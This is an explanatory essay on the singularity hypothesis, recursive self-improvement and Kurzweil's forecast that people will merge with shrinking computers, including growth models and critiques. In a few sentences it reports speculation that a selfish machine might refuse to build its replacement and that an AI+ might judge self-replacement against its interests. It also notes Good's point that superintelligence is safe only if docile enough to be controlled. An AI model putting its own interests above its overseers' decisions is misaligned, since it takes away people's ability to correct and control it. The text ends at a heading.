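# The Singularity Hypothesis and the Claim That Computers Will Shrink, Grow in Power and Merge with the Body

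## What the two claims say and how they are related

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that some quantity, in most versions machine intelligence, will grow at an accelerating rate and cause a break in human history. Supporters of the best-known version argue that machines able to improve their own design will build better machines, which will build still better ones, until machine intelligence far exceeds that of any human. They call this rapid rise an intelligence explosion.

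Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, adds a second claim to the singularity hypothesis. Computers have grown smaller and more powerful for decades, and Kurzweil expects this to continue until they work inside the body and brain, some as nanobots (hypothetical robots the size of a blood cell or smaller). A person's thinking would then run partly on machines. Kurzweil presents this merger as the way for people to share in the growth of machine intelligence and avoid falling behind it.

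The two claims rest on different premises, and a person can accept either one and reject the other. Readers often take them for a single forecast because his books made both famous.

### Recursive self-improvement

An intelligence explosion would come about through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In outline, people would build a machine slightly better than they are at designing AI systems and have it design its own successor. The successor would be a better designer than the machine that made it, so it would find improvements its maker missed, or find the same ones sooner, and build a successor of its own. The time each round takes is called the generation time. If generation times keep shrinking and the gains per round don't shrink, progress speeds up even if people work no harder.

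Only some kinds of self-improvement could lead to an intelligence explosion. A chatbot that rereads its answer and corrects a mistake improves the answer but not its skill at building AI systems. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, distinguish the kinds using a scale that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015. At the lowest level, a program changes its own code without necessarily getting better at anything, like a computer virus that keeps rewriting itself. Weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method and has diminishing returns. Strong self-improvement raises the capacity to improve, which an explosion requires. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached this level.

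They also treat recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process, and the singularity as the state in which the process ends. Other writers separate the terms less strictly. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for instance, use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as names for the same chain of events, in which human-level AI leads fairly quickly to systems far more capable than all of humanity.

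### Exponential, super-exponential and singular growth

"Accelerating" can mean several very different things. A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year, so each doubling takes the same time. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage itself keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Singular growth is an extreme case of super-exponential growth in which the doubling times shorten so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, and the equation gives an infinite value at a definite date.

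The table shows how many years a hypothetical quantity takes to reach each level. The quantity starts at 1 and doubles in the first year.

| Level | Exponential (every doubling takes 1 year) | Super-exponential but never infinite (doublings take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 ... of a year) | Singular (doublings take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 ... of a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.83 | 1.75 |
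| 16 | 4 | 2.08 | 1.875 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.998 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 3.60 | 1.999998 |
| Infinity | never | never | 2 |

The two faster patterns are almost impossible to tell apart over the first few doublings, which is one reason past data seldom show which one a quantity is following. If the waits between doublings are 1, 1/2, 1/3 years and so on, their sum grows without limit, so the quantity stays finite at every date, however large it becomes. If the waits are 1, 1/2, 1/4 years and so on, they add up to two years, and the equation has no value for any later date.

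No physical quantity becomes infinite, so a singular equation must stop describing its subject before the date at which it predicts infinity. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives the example of world population. A famous 1960 model fitted the population figures of its time with a curve that reached infinity by 2026. Growth then slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the total would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

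An intelligence explosion need not be infinite, or even singular. The philosopher David Chalmers models one with exponential growth, although most authors assume something faster. Thorstad illustrates why with figures. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2 percent a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. In a singular model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. Steady doubling is acceleration only in the sense that the absolute gain per year rises, since the percentage gain stays constant. A claim that progress is "accelerating" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which of the two is rising.

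### A short history of the term

The idea is older than computers. In essays from 1904 and 1909, the American writer Henry Adams measured technological progress by how much coal society burned and proposed a formula for the acceleration of this progress. He drew history as a curve approaching a vertical line and expected the curve to reach that line by about 2025.

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Stanislaw Ulam's account of a conversation with his friend and fellow mathematician John von Neumann. Ulam recalled it in *John von Neumann*, a tribute he published in 1958, the year after his friend's death. They had discussed the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, and it does not mention intelligent machines.

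The British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) imagined that engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then at greater expense one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more, one with that of the baby Newton. They could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". An explosive development in science would follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which nearly all later writers cite, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such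 machine before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the event its present name. He first used the term on a panel in 1982 and first used it in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction (entry *Singularity*) lists that passage as the earliest example of this use. Vinge compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole because nobody living before it could see what lay beyond it. He restated the idea at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and Vinge added that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He read von Neumann as still thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered the creation of a superhuman intellect the essence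 of the singularity.

Kurzweil approached the subject through hardware. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he set out his law of accelerating returns, the thesis that information technologies improve exponentially because a new technology takes over whenever an old one stalls. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) popularized the word "singularity". In it, he predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

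### What every version has in common

"Singularity" has so many uses that Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, devotes a whole review to the competing definitions and models. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), the editors of the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, made the most useful attempt to find what all accounts share. They identified two elements, the acceleration of some quantity and a discontinuity in history. Thorstad makes this test easier to apply by splitting it into three parts: a named quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity.

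Authors choose very different quantities. Adams used coal. Kurzweil uses, among other measures, the number of computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. Good's argument concerns intelligence, above all skill at designing machines. Engineers can measure computations per dollar with some precision, but intelligence has no agreed unit, and several philosophers doubt that a single scale of general intelligence exists. A long, well-documented curve for computing power therefore supports a claim about intelligence only with a further argument linking the two.

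Descriptions of the discontinuity vary just as widely. Eden and colleagues found accounts in which it takes a few hours and others in which it takes years. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set their minimum at a hundred to a thousand times the human level of general intelligence, while Chalmers considers a machine as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. Some recent uses of the word "singularity" involve no discontinuity. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", but he described the transition as one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point, which does not meet Eden and colleagues' test for a singularity.

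### Why the two claims are independent

Good's argument depends on a machine that excels at designing machines. The machine's size and location don't matter, and the successor he imagined in 1962 was larger than its designer. An ultraintelligent machine could fill a warehouse and communicate with people through a keyboard. If the self-improvement loop works, the intelligence explosion happens whether or not anyone puts a computer into a brain.

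The merger has other requirements. Computers must become small enough to enter the body, remain powerful at that size, survive in living tissue and exchange signals with the brain in a way that helps a person think. Human engineers could in principle design all of these devices at the industry's usual pace. It is therefore logically possible for the merger to happen even if AI improves only as fast as laboratories add staff and hardware.

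A person can therefore accept both claims, either one alone, or neither. Three of these four positions have well-known holders, if we count Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who maintains that technological progress always levels off after a period of apparent acceleration. Such a levelling would stop both the loop and the shrinking of computers. The example for the fourth position is an imaginary person.

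| | Intelligence explosion | No intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Merger | Kurzweil: machine intelligence passes that of all humanity, and people join with it | An imagined maker of brain implants: computers move into the brain, but AI gets better only as fast as people work on it |
| No merger | Good: machines design machines, and human intelligence stays far behind | Modis: progress levels off before either can happen |

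Good's reasoning does not depend on people merging with machines, but he did not argue against merger. Kurzweil expects gradual exponential growth, while Good and Vinge expect a sudden runaway once machines take over the design work. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that the various meanings of "singularity" contradict one another for similar reasons. Kurzweil extends today's curves smoothly past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with Good's abrupt upswing or Vinge's view that nobody can predict what comes after.

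The two claims are logically independent, but either development could affect the other. An intelligence explosion might produce the engineering that nanobots require, or it might make the merger pointless if machines came to think so well that a connected brain added nothing. On Vinge's account, a merger could also set off the explosion. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so, biological improvement of the brain, and a connection between person and computer so intimate that the user may count as superhumanly intelligent. He thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence is the easier route, since the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans.

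### Two events under one name

Good and Kurzweil describe different events, although later writers call both a "singularity". Good used the word "explosion", and for him the decisive moment comes when people build the first ultraintelligent machine. It would be the last invention they need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In his account, intelligence grows in machines that remain separate from people. In Kurzweil's singularity, human intelligence expands as well, and he expects no distinction between human and machine to remain afterwards.

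Either event could happen without the other. By 2045, machines in data centres could far outthink every person and design all their own successors, while no one has even an implant. That would be the intelligence explosion that Good described, without the merger that Kurzweil predicted. Alternatively, most people could think with the help of computers in their brains while human teams still design those computers at the usual pace, in which case the merger would have happened but not the explosion. Evidence about one may have no bearing on the other, so it makes little sense to ask whether "the singularity" is coming before settling which is meant.

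The dispute turns on four questions. The explosion depends on the answer to the first of them, and the merger on the other three.

1. Does the self-improvement loop sustain itself? Each generation of AI systems would have to speed up the work on the next one by more than the remaining problems slow it down, with no growth in human labour or computing hardware to help.
2. Can computers keep shrinking while they gain power? The trend has lasted for decades, but heat and the size of atoms may set limits to it.
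3. Can devices that small work inside the body and brain, where they would need a supply of energy and would have to do no harm to the tissue around them?
4. Would a connected person gain intelligence, as opposed to quicker access to a machine that has it, and would he or she remain the same person afterwards?

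## The case for runaway machine self-improvement

People who predict an intelligence explosion expect machine self-improvement to continue because each round produces a better designer for the next. I. J. Good gave this argument in a few sentences, and Chalmers and Bostrom later supplied premises he had left out.

### From better machines to an explosion

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already predicted an "explosion" once machines could design better machines. With his 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine, the argument has four steps:

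1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone, because an explosion takes many rounds of improvement and a machine that "could design even better machines" completes only one. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left the repetition implicit.

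Step 3 also compares the machine with human designers, but the loop requires it to design a machine better than itself. Chalmers (2010) supplies the missing step in *The Singularity*. If people designed the machine, it is one of the machines that people can design. It can design a machine better than any of those, so it can design one better than itself.

That argument covers a single round. An explosion also requires the successors to keep finding improvements of a useful size, finish their rounds quickly and be willing to do the work. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, so that machines could become superb at retrieving information and still look uninspired beside gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists, but he did not argue for those odds. He also saw that a selfish machine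 might refuse to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Vinge (2003), in *Technological Singularity*, saw no reason why smarter entities would not create still smarter ones on a still shorter time scale.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later recast Good's claim in economic terms, as a claim about how fast a mind improves when it reinvests its thinking in improving itself. When Good wrote "unquestionably", he assumed that the returns on this investment would stay high.

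### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers turned Good's sentences into an argument whose premises a critic can challenge one at a time. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one far more intelligent than any human.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
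3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument does not depend on AI arriving soon. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not by 2100.

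Chalmers gives two reasons to expect AI at all. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Some philosophers object that a simulated brain would not really think or understand. Chalmers sets this objection aside by judging intelligence by behaviour alone, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

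The move from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Biological reproduction does not, because people cannot have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation, the close simulation of a particular brain, does not qualify either, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers thinks that even a non-extendible method would help researchers find an extendible one. An opponent would have to hold that intelligence, or our ability to create it, happens to reach its limit at the human level, which Chalmers finds implausible.

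The last step, from AI+ to AI++, contains Good's loop. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its maker by some percentage, and every system can create a successor that exceeds it by at least the same percentage. By mathematical induction, the series eventually passes any fixed multiple of human intelligence. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original maker.

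### The proportionality thesis

The induction holds only if an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument and perhaps the most promising one for an opponent to attack.

He illustrates how it could fail with a series in which each generation's percentage gain is half the previous one, starting with 10 percent, then 5 percent, then 2.5 percent. A system that starts at 100 goes to 110, 115.5 and 118.4, and its descendants never pass 122. Every machine in the series builds a better one, as Good said it would, but the gains shrink too quickly to produce an explosion.

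Chalmers defends the thesis by pointing out that small differences in ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design. Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. A 10 percent gain might therefore bring breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10 percent. The example shows how much talent matters when designers of different ability face the same problem, but the induction also requires talent to grow faster than the problems get harder from one generation to the next, which the example does not show. Thorstad disputes the thesis, and Chalmers claims only a prima facie case for it. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his article and expressed mild disappointment that none had concentrated on the thesis.

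The thesis holds if one type of machine can keep building better machines of its own type until they reach superintelligence, even if other systems cannot do this and the improvement eventually stops. Chalmers adds that even with diminishing returns, a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

He also answers those who doubt that general intelligence is a single measurable thing. The argument works for any capacity that helps a system create others with more of it. Programming ability is a plausible candidate, since a better programmer can write a better programming system. Other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, would then grow to the extent that they correlate with programming ability. Where they don't, the machines might still become better at building systems that have them. For instance, skill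 at design might help a machine create happy machines even if it doesn't make the machine itself happy.

Defeaters stop a process that would otherwise have worked, whereas diminishing returns would make the argument fail even if nothing interfered with the machines. Chalmers lists wars, other disasters and shortages of energy or money, but thinks a lack of motivation is more likely to stop an explosion. People might ban the research, or an AI+ might conclude that creating a successor was against its interests. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would probably not attempt one, for fear that a foreign power would get there first. A single AI+ that strongly valued creating successors might be enough to set off the explosion if it came first, but if other AI+ systems already existed, they might be able to restrain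 it.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom took up the question of speed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He models a system's improvement with one formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, treats the formula as true by definition, so whether an explosion follows depends on how the two quantities change.

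Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise twice. The first rise would come when a system reaches human level and attracts interest and money. The second would come later, if the system reaches what he calls the crossover, the point at which it contributes most of the effort to improve itself. The guide uses Google to show how weak the feedback is before the crossover. If Google made its search engine 10 percent faster, and its employees spent 0.5 percent of their working time searching, the company would save 0.05 percent of its working time, so its next improvement would arrive only slightly sooner. The feedback would become strong only if Google's products did most of what its employees need done. Ord lists small cases of AI already contributing to AI research, such as a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices, and AI companies now report that their systems do a growing share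 of this research.

A simple calculation shows why recalcitrance matters after the crossover. Suppose optimisation power equals the system's own intelligence, and both intelligence and recalcitrance start at 1.

| Recalcitrance | Intelligence after 6 months | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 1.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Stays constant | 1.65 | 2.72 | 148 |
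| Falls in proportion as intelligence rises | 2 | infinite | no value |

A system's intelligence grows exponentially if its recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it further, stays constant, because a system twice as intelligent improves twice as fast. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, the system gains the same fixed amount each year.

Bostrom admits that the recalcitrance of AI is hard to judge, but he gives several reasons why it might be low around the human level:

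- Researchers might lack only one key insight while everything else is ready, so that finding it would release a large improvement at once.
- People might overestimate how hard progress is because all systems below the human level look equally stupid to them.
- A machine that could read well might quickly absorb the knowledge that civilization has already written down.
- Its owners could enlarge it by orders of magnitude simply by buying more hardware.

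He concludes that getting from human-level AI to superintelligence will probably take between minutes and years, although he does not rule out decades or centuries.

*Superintelligence 6* is sceptical of these arguments. Text and hardware are useful to systems below the human level too, so developers would probably have exploited both before a machine reached that level. They have since done so with text, training language models on much of the public web from the start. Any field could be missing a key insight, so that possibility gives no special reason to expect one in AI. *Superintelligence 6* also uses renewable energy to test whether extra money speeds up a technology. Public funding rose steeply around 1980 and then fell back, but the indicators of technical progress responded surprisingly little. This was a quick look at one field, but it weakens the idea that attention alone would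 bring AI to the crossover.

Without the easy gains, the case for a fast intelligence explosion depends mostly on how much the machines contribute to their own improvement after the crossover. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out that Bostrom offered his equations as illustrations, not forecasts, and wrote that the assumption of constant recalcitrance would fail near the physical limits of information processing, "if not sooner".

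### Researchers who run on the computers they design

Another argument for an explosion requires machines to become faster but not cleverer. Computers have long doubled in speed at regular intervals. If the researchers who design them were programs, each faster computer would also make its designers think faster. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (1996), a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky argued that because computing power doubles every two subjective years (years as the researchers experience them), it reaches infinity four years after the researchers reach human equivalence.

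The first doubling takes two calendar years because the researchers still think at human speed. They then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one. The next two doublings take six months and three months. The times add up to 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years. Ten doublings make the computers 1,024 times as fast, and the tenth ends about 34 hours before the four years are up.

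The result depends on the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work. The economist Robin Hanson had objected that each gain in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to achieve it. Yudkowsky answered that when hardware speeds up its own designers, its speed can outpace any growth in a task's difficulty. But this answer assumes that designing the hardware does not itself get harder. Hanson (1996), in a reply under the same title, asked for a more detailed argument that the doubling time would stay constant in subjective years, and added that computing power is not the same as smartness.

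The table shows what happens when the work does get harder. In every row, the first doubling takes two years and each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast.

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Calendar years for the first four doublings | When the series reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | after 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | after 8 years |
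| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 | never |
| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | never |

The argument therefore still holds if each improvement takes somewhat more work than the last. But if the work doubles each time, the extra speed only keeps progress at its old pace, and if the work triples, progress slows.

Yudkowsky's series also assumes that all the work is thinking. Suppose that six months of the original two years go into making and testing chips, and that faster researchers cannot shorten this part. The first four doublings then take 2, 1.25, 0.88 and 0.69 years, and no later one takes less than half a year. Growth would still be very fast, but it would settle into an ordinary exponential. Ord shows that, in general, growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

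Chalmers traces the speed argument to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Solomonoff, one of the early AI researchers, did not use the series of shrinking waits. He asked what would happen if people kept spending money on artificial computer scientists while the price of computing fell. His model has two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and starts at 1, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending. In the first equation, the community grows faster when spending is higher or computing is cheaper. In the second, doubling the size of the community doubles the percentage growth rate of computing power per dollar. Solomonoff set A so that a community of constant size would halve the price of computing every four years.

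In these equations, more researchers make computing cheaper, and cheaper computing buys more researchers. Once c is large, its growth is roughly proportional to its own square, so doubling the community makes it grow about four times as fast. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy the equivalent of the whole human research community, and c reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years, less than five times as long as when R is 1.

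Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion dollars. Forty years of falling prices would bring the total down to 100 million dollars. Spending ten million dollars a year would then lead to the "infinity point" in about 11 more years. He did not expect a real infinity, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely in that time.

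He said the critical assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. His equations represent this with a constant, A, so that a researcher has the same percentage effect on prices however good computers have already become. He wrote that the fall had lasted only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. For progress beyond the technologies then in sight, he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

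### Why people would fall behind

People can improve their own thinking too, but Bostrom expects each method to be slow or to run out. Better diet and public health bring steeply diminishing returns. Drugs may still offer some easy gains because few researchers have looked for them. Genetic improvement takes effect only after children grow up. People already put vast effort into organising themselves better, and the world becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year.

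People can copy a trained machine instead of training each new one from scratch. Solomonoff wrote that the first very intelligent machine would be expensive to train, but that its owners could then transfer its memory to the next machine at little cost. He also expected a machine with n times the capacity of one human to do far more than n times as much science, because its parts would share everything they knew in full detail, while human scientists have to put their ideas into words. Good similarly contrasted machines with committees, whose members rely on slow speech, and expected electronic components to work about a million times as fast as a neuron. He also suggested that the human head may already be about as large as it can be without making people top-heavy.

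Implants might remove some of these limits, but the loop does not depend on them. Solomonoff's equations contain the number of researchers, the price of computing and the money spent. An implant changes none of these unless it makes the person a better researcher. Good imagined robots doing manual work, with their "brains" in the main machines, which would direct the bodies from a distance.

Chalmers thinks an intelligence explosion could begin with people who have brain implants, because they might find further enhancements that nobody else could. But as long as they kept a biological core, the speed of living tissue and perhaps the brain's architecture would limit their progress. He therefore suspects that such enhancement would be "at best a first stage". After that, either the enhanced people would replace that core entirely, or wholly artificial systems would overtake them. The first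 possibility leads him to ask whether a person could survive uploading.

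## The case that people will merge with shrinking computers

Kurzweil accepts that the biological core of an enhanced person would barely change, which is the limit Chalmers pointed to. He still expects people to keep up with machines by adding an artificial part to their minds, which would improve as fast as computers do and eventually do almost all of their thinking.

Kurzweil reasons from two trends, the falling price of computing and the shrinking of computers. If both continue, he argues, nanobots could enter the brain and connect it to far larger computers outside the body. He made this case at length in *The Singularity Is Near*, updated it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* and has given shorter versions in his talks. He cites his forecasting record as evidence that the method works.

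### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil began collecting data on technology around 1980 because he had concluded that most inventions fail from bad timing, and he wanted to design products for the world that would exist when he finished them. This work led to his law of accelerating returns. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) claims that measures such as how much computing a dollar buys follow curves smooth enough to predict, although he does not claim to know which company or product will succeed.

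His main evidence is a graph of computing per dollar that starts with the US census of 1890, the first that the government automated. Five kinds of technology, which he calls paradigms, carried the curve upward in turn:

1. Electromechanical machines, such as the punched-card equipment of the 1890 census
2. Relays, which are switches worked by electromagnets
3. Vacuum tubes
4. Individual transistors
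5. Integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip

Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth paradigm, so Kurzweil does not expect the trend to end when Moore's law does. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, starting slowly, growing rapidly and then levelling off. As it levels off, researchers have more reason to look for a replacement. In the 1950s, for instance, the industry moved to transistors when engineers could no longer make vacuum tubes smaller and cheaper. In 2005, Kurzweil expected progress in integrated circuits to slow by about 2020 and three-dimensional circuits, probably made of carbon nanotubes, to replace them.

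He gives two reasons why the growth drives further growth. Engineers use the latest technology to design the next one, and a successful industry attracts more money, which speeds up its progress. He therefore calls the growth of computing "doubly exponential", meaning that the percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially. Such growth is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date. He accepts that physics sets a limit, but calculates that people could expand their intelligence trillions-fold before reaching it late this century.

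The law covers only information technologies. Some critics pointed out that razors had gone from one blade to two to four, and asked where the eight-blade razors were. Kurzweil answered that razors are not yet an information technology. He thinks storing or processing a bit takes so few resources that there is always room for a better method, which is not true of shaving.

This restriction matters for the merger because a device in the brain has to work with living tissue as well as process information. Kurzweil answers that medicine has itself become an information technology. From the start of the Human Genome Project in 1990, the amount of genetic data doubled and the cost of reading each base pair halved every year. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil confuses data with insight. Researchers may collect data exponentially while the understanding of biology needed for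 a brain implant grows only linearly.

The curve for computing is much better documented, but four successful transitions between five paradigms don't show that a successor will always turn up. Pressure to find a sixth paradigm makes people search for one but doesn't guarantee that it exists. Solomonoff, whose model relied on the same expectation, called that expectation a faith. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, also doubts that the curve is doubly exponential. He thinks Kurzweil got that shape in one case by fitting a curve to points from the silicon era and a single much older point, which bent the curve upward. Chip engineers at the time widely expected the unusually fast progress of those years to end soon, and Luu argues that Kurzweil missed this because he looked at the curve's shape instead of its causes.

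### From a building to a blood cell

In his talks, Kurzweil often compares a phone with the one computer that everyone at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shared when he was a student there in the late 1960s. That computer filled a building. By 2009, he said, the computer in a phone was a million times cheaper, a million times smaller and a thousand times more powerful, which works out to a billion times as much computing per dollar. He expected the same gain again within 25 years, when a computer that fit in a pocket in 2009 would fit inside a blood cell.

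A billion-fold gain is about 30 doublings. The first 30 took around 40 years, or 16 months each. To repeat them in 25 years, engineers would need a doubling every 10 months. Kurzweil is predicting faster progress than he had seen, as his doubly exponential curve implies, although "again" suggests the same pace. The billion-fold figure also measures price, not size. A blood cell has roughly a trillionth of the volume of a phone, so engineers would have to shrink the computer far more than they did the first time.

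*The Singularity Is Near* makes similarly steep forecasts. Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs about 10^16 (ten quadrillion) calculations per second and predicted that a thousand dollars would buy this much computing by around 2020. By 2045, he predicted, the same sum would buy 10^26 calculations per second, the capacity of ten billion brains. Computing per dollar would have to double every nine months between those dates. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, he reasoned, the machine intelligence added in one year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

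The forecast for 2020 was wrong by his own estimate of the brain's computing power. A graphics card that cost about 700 dollars that year performed roughly 3 × 10^13 standard operations per second, so a thousand dollars bought less than a hundredth of what he had predicted. Counting the less precise arithmetic that AI systems use narrows the gap but does not close it. Computing became far cheaper between 2005 and 2020, but not as fast as his later dates require.

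### How the brain would connect to the cloud

In *Human Body Version 2.0*, Kurzweil (2003) proposed redesigning the body organ by organ, beginning with digestion rather than the brain. Nanobots in the gut and blood would first pick out the nutrients a person needs. Later, a person would wear a belt or undershirt loaded with nanobots that carry nutrients in through the skin, while other nanobots carry waste out. Robotic blood cells, such as the artificial red cells designed by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, would move under their own power and make the heart unnecessary. Once the lungs, kidneys and liver were also gone, a person would still have a skeleton, skin, sex organs, a mouth and upper oesophagus, and a brain.

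He thought people would accept all this because it would happen "one benign step at a time". He wrote that few would give up their stomachs for the first release and most would wait for version 2.1 or 2.2, like the many people who kept their typewriters when word processors appeared.

He listed devices that already existed or were in development as evidence that the process had begun. A researcher in Chicago had cured diabetes in rats with a capsule whose pores, seven nanometres wide, let insulin out but kept antibodies away from the cells inside. Cochlear implants let deaf people use the telephone, and brain implants relieved the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. These examples show that people can benefit from artificial devices inside the body, including some that exchange signals with nerves. But the capsule was a container, not a robot, and surgeons have to put the implants in place.

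Nanobots would avoid the need for surgery by reaching the brain through its capillaries, the finest blood vessels, which run close to nearly every neuron. Kurzweil already preferred this route to surgical implants in testimony on nanotechnology in 2003, according to a press release from Subsense (2026), a company developing brain–computer interfaces. In a TED talk in 2014, he said that nanobots would "connect our neocortex to a synthetic neocortex in the cloud". The neocortex is the outer layer of the brain, which handles perception, language and reasoning, and "the cloud" means data-centre computers reached over a network. He expects this connection in the 2030s.

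He describes the neocortex as a hierarchy of about 300 million modules that each recognise a pattern. Modules near the bottom respond to simple things such as the crossbar of a letter A, those above them to whole letters and words, and those near the top to qualities such as humour. A connected brain could add artificial modules above its own. In the talk, he imagined seeing someone important walk towards him and having three seconds to think of a clever remark. If his own modules were not enough, he would borrow a billion more. A phone already does something similar when it sends a difficult search to thousands of computers for a second or two.

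In this version of the plan, the nanobots need not be powerful computers. They have to pick up signals from neurons, pass them on and deliver the answers, while machines in data centres do most of the computing. Computers would not have to shrink as far as they would to fit a whole phone inside a blood cell, but the connection would have to do more, because it would carry thoughts in both directions.

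Kurzweil argues from evolution that a larger neocortex would make people more intelligent. About two million years ago, our ancestors developed larger foreheads and with them more neocortex. He regards this as only a change in quantity, yet it allowed people to invent language, art and science. The skull limited this growth because a larger head would have made birth impossible, but an extension of the neocortex in the cloud would not have that limit.

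He told the *Observer*, a British newspaper, in June 2024 that people would expand their intelligence a million times by 2045. The biological part would stay the same, so all of the increase would come from the artificial part. If the two were equal in 2035, the artificial part would have to double every six months to be a million times larger ten years later. Some of that growth could come from renting more machines rather than from cheaper computing. The million-fold figure makes sense as a measure of computing capacity, but not obviously as a measure of intelligence.

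### Why he expects merger and not replacement

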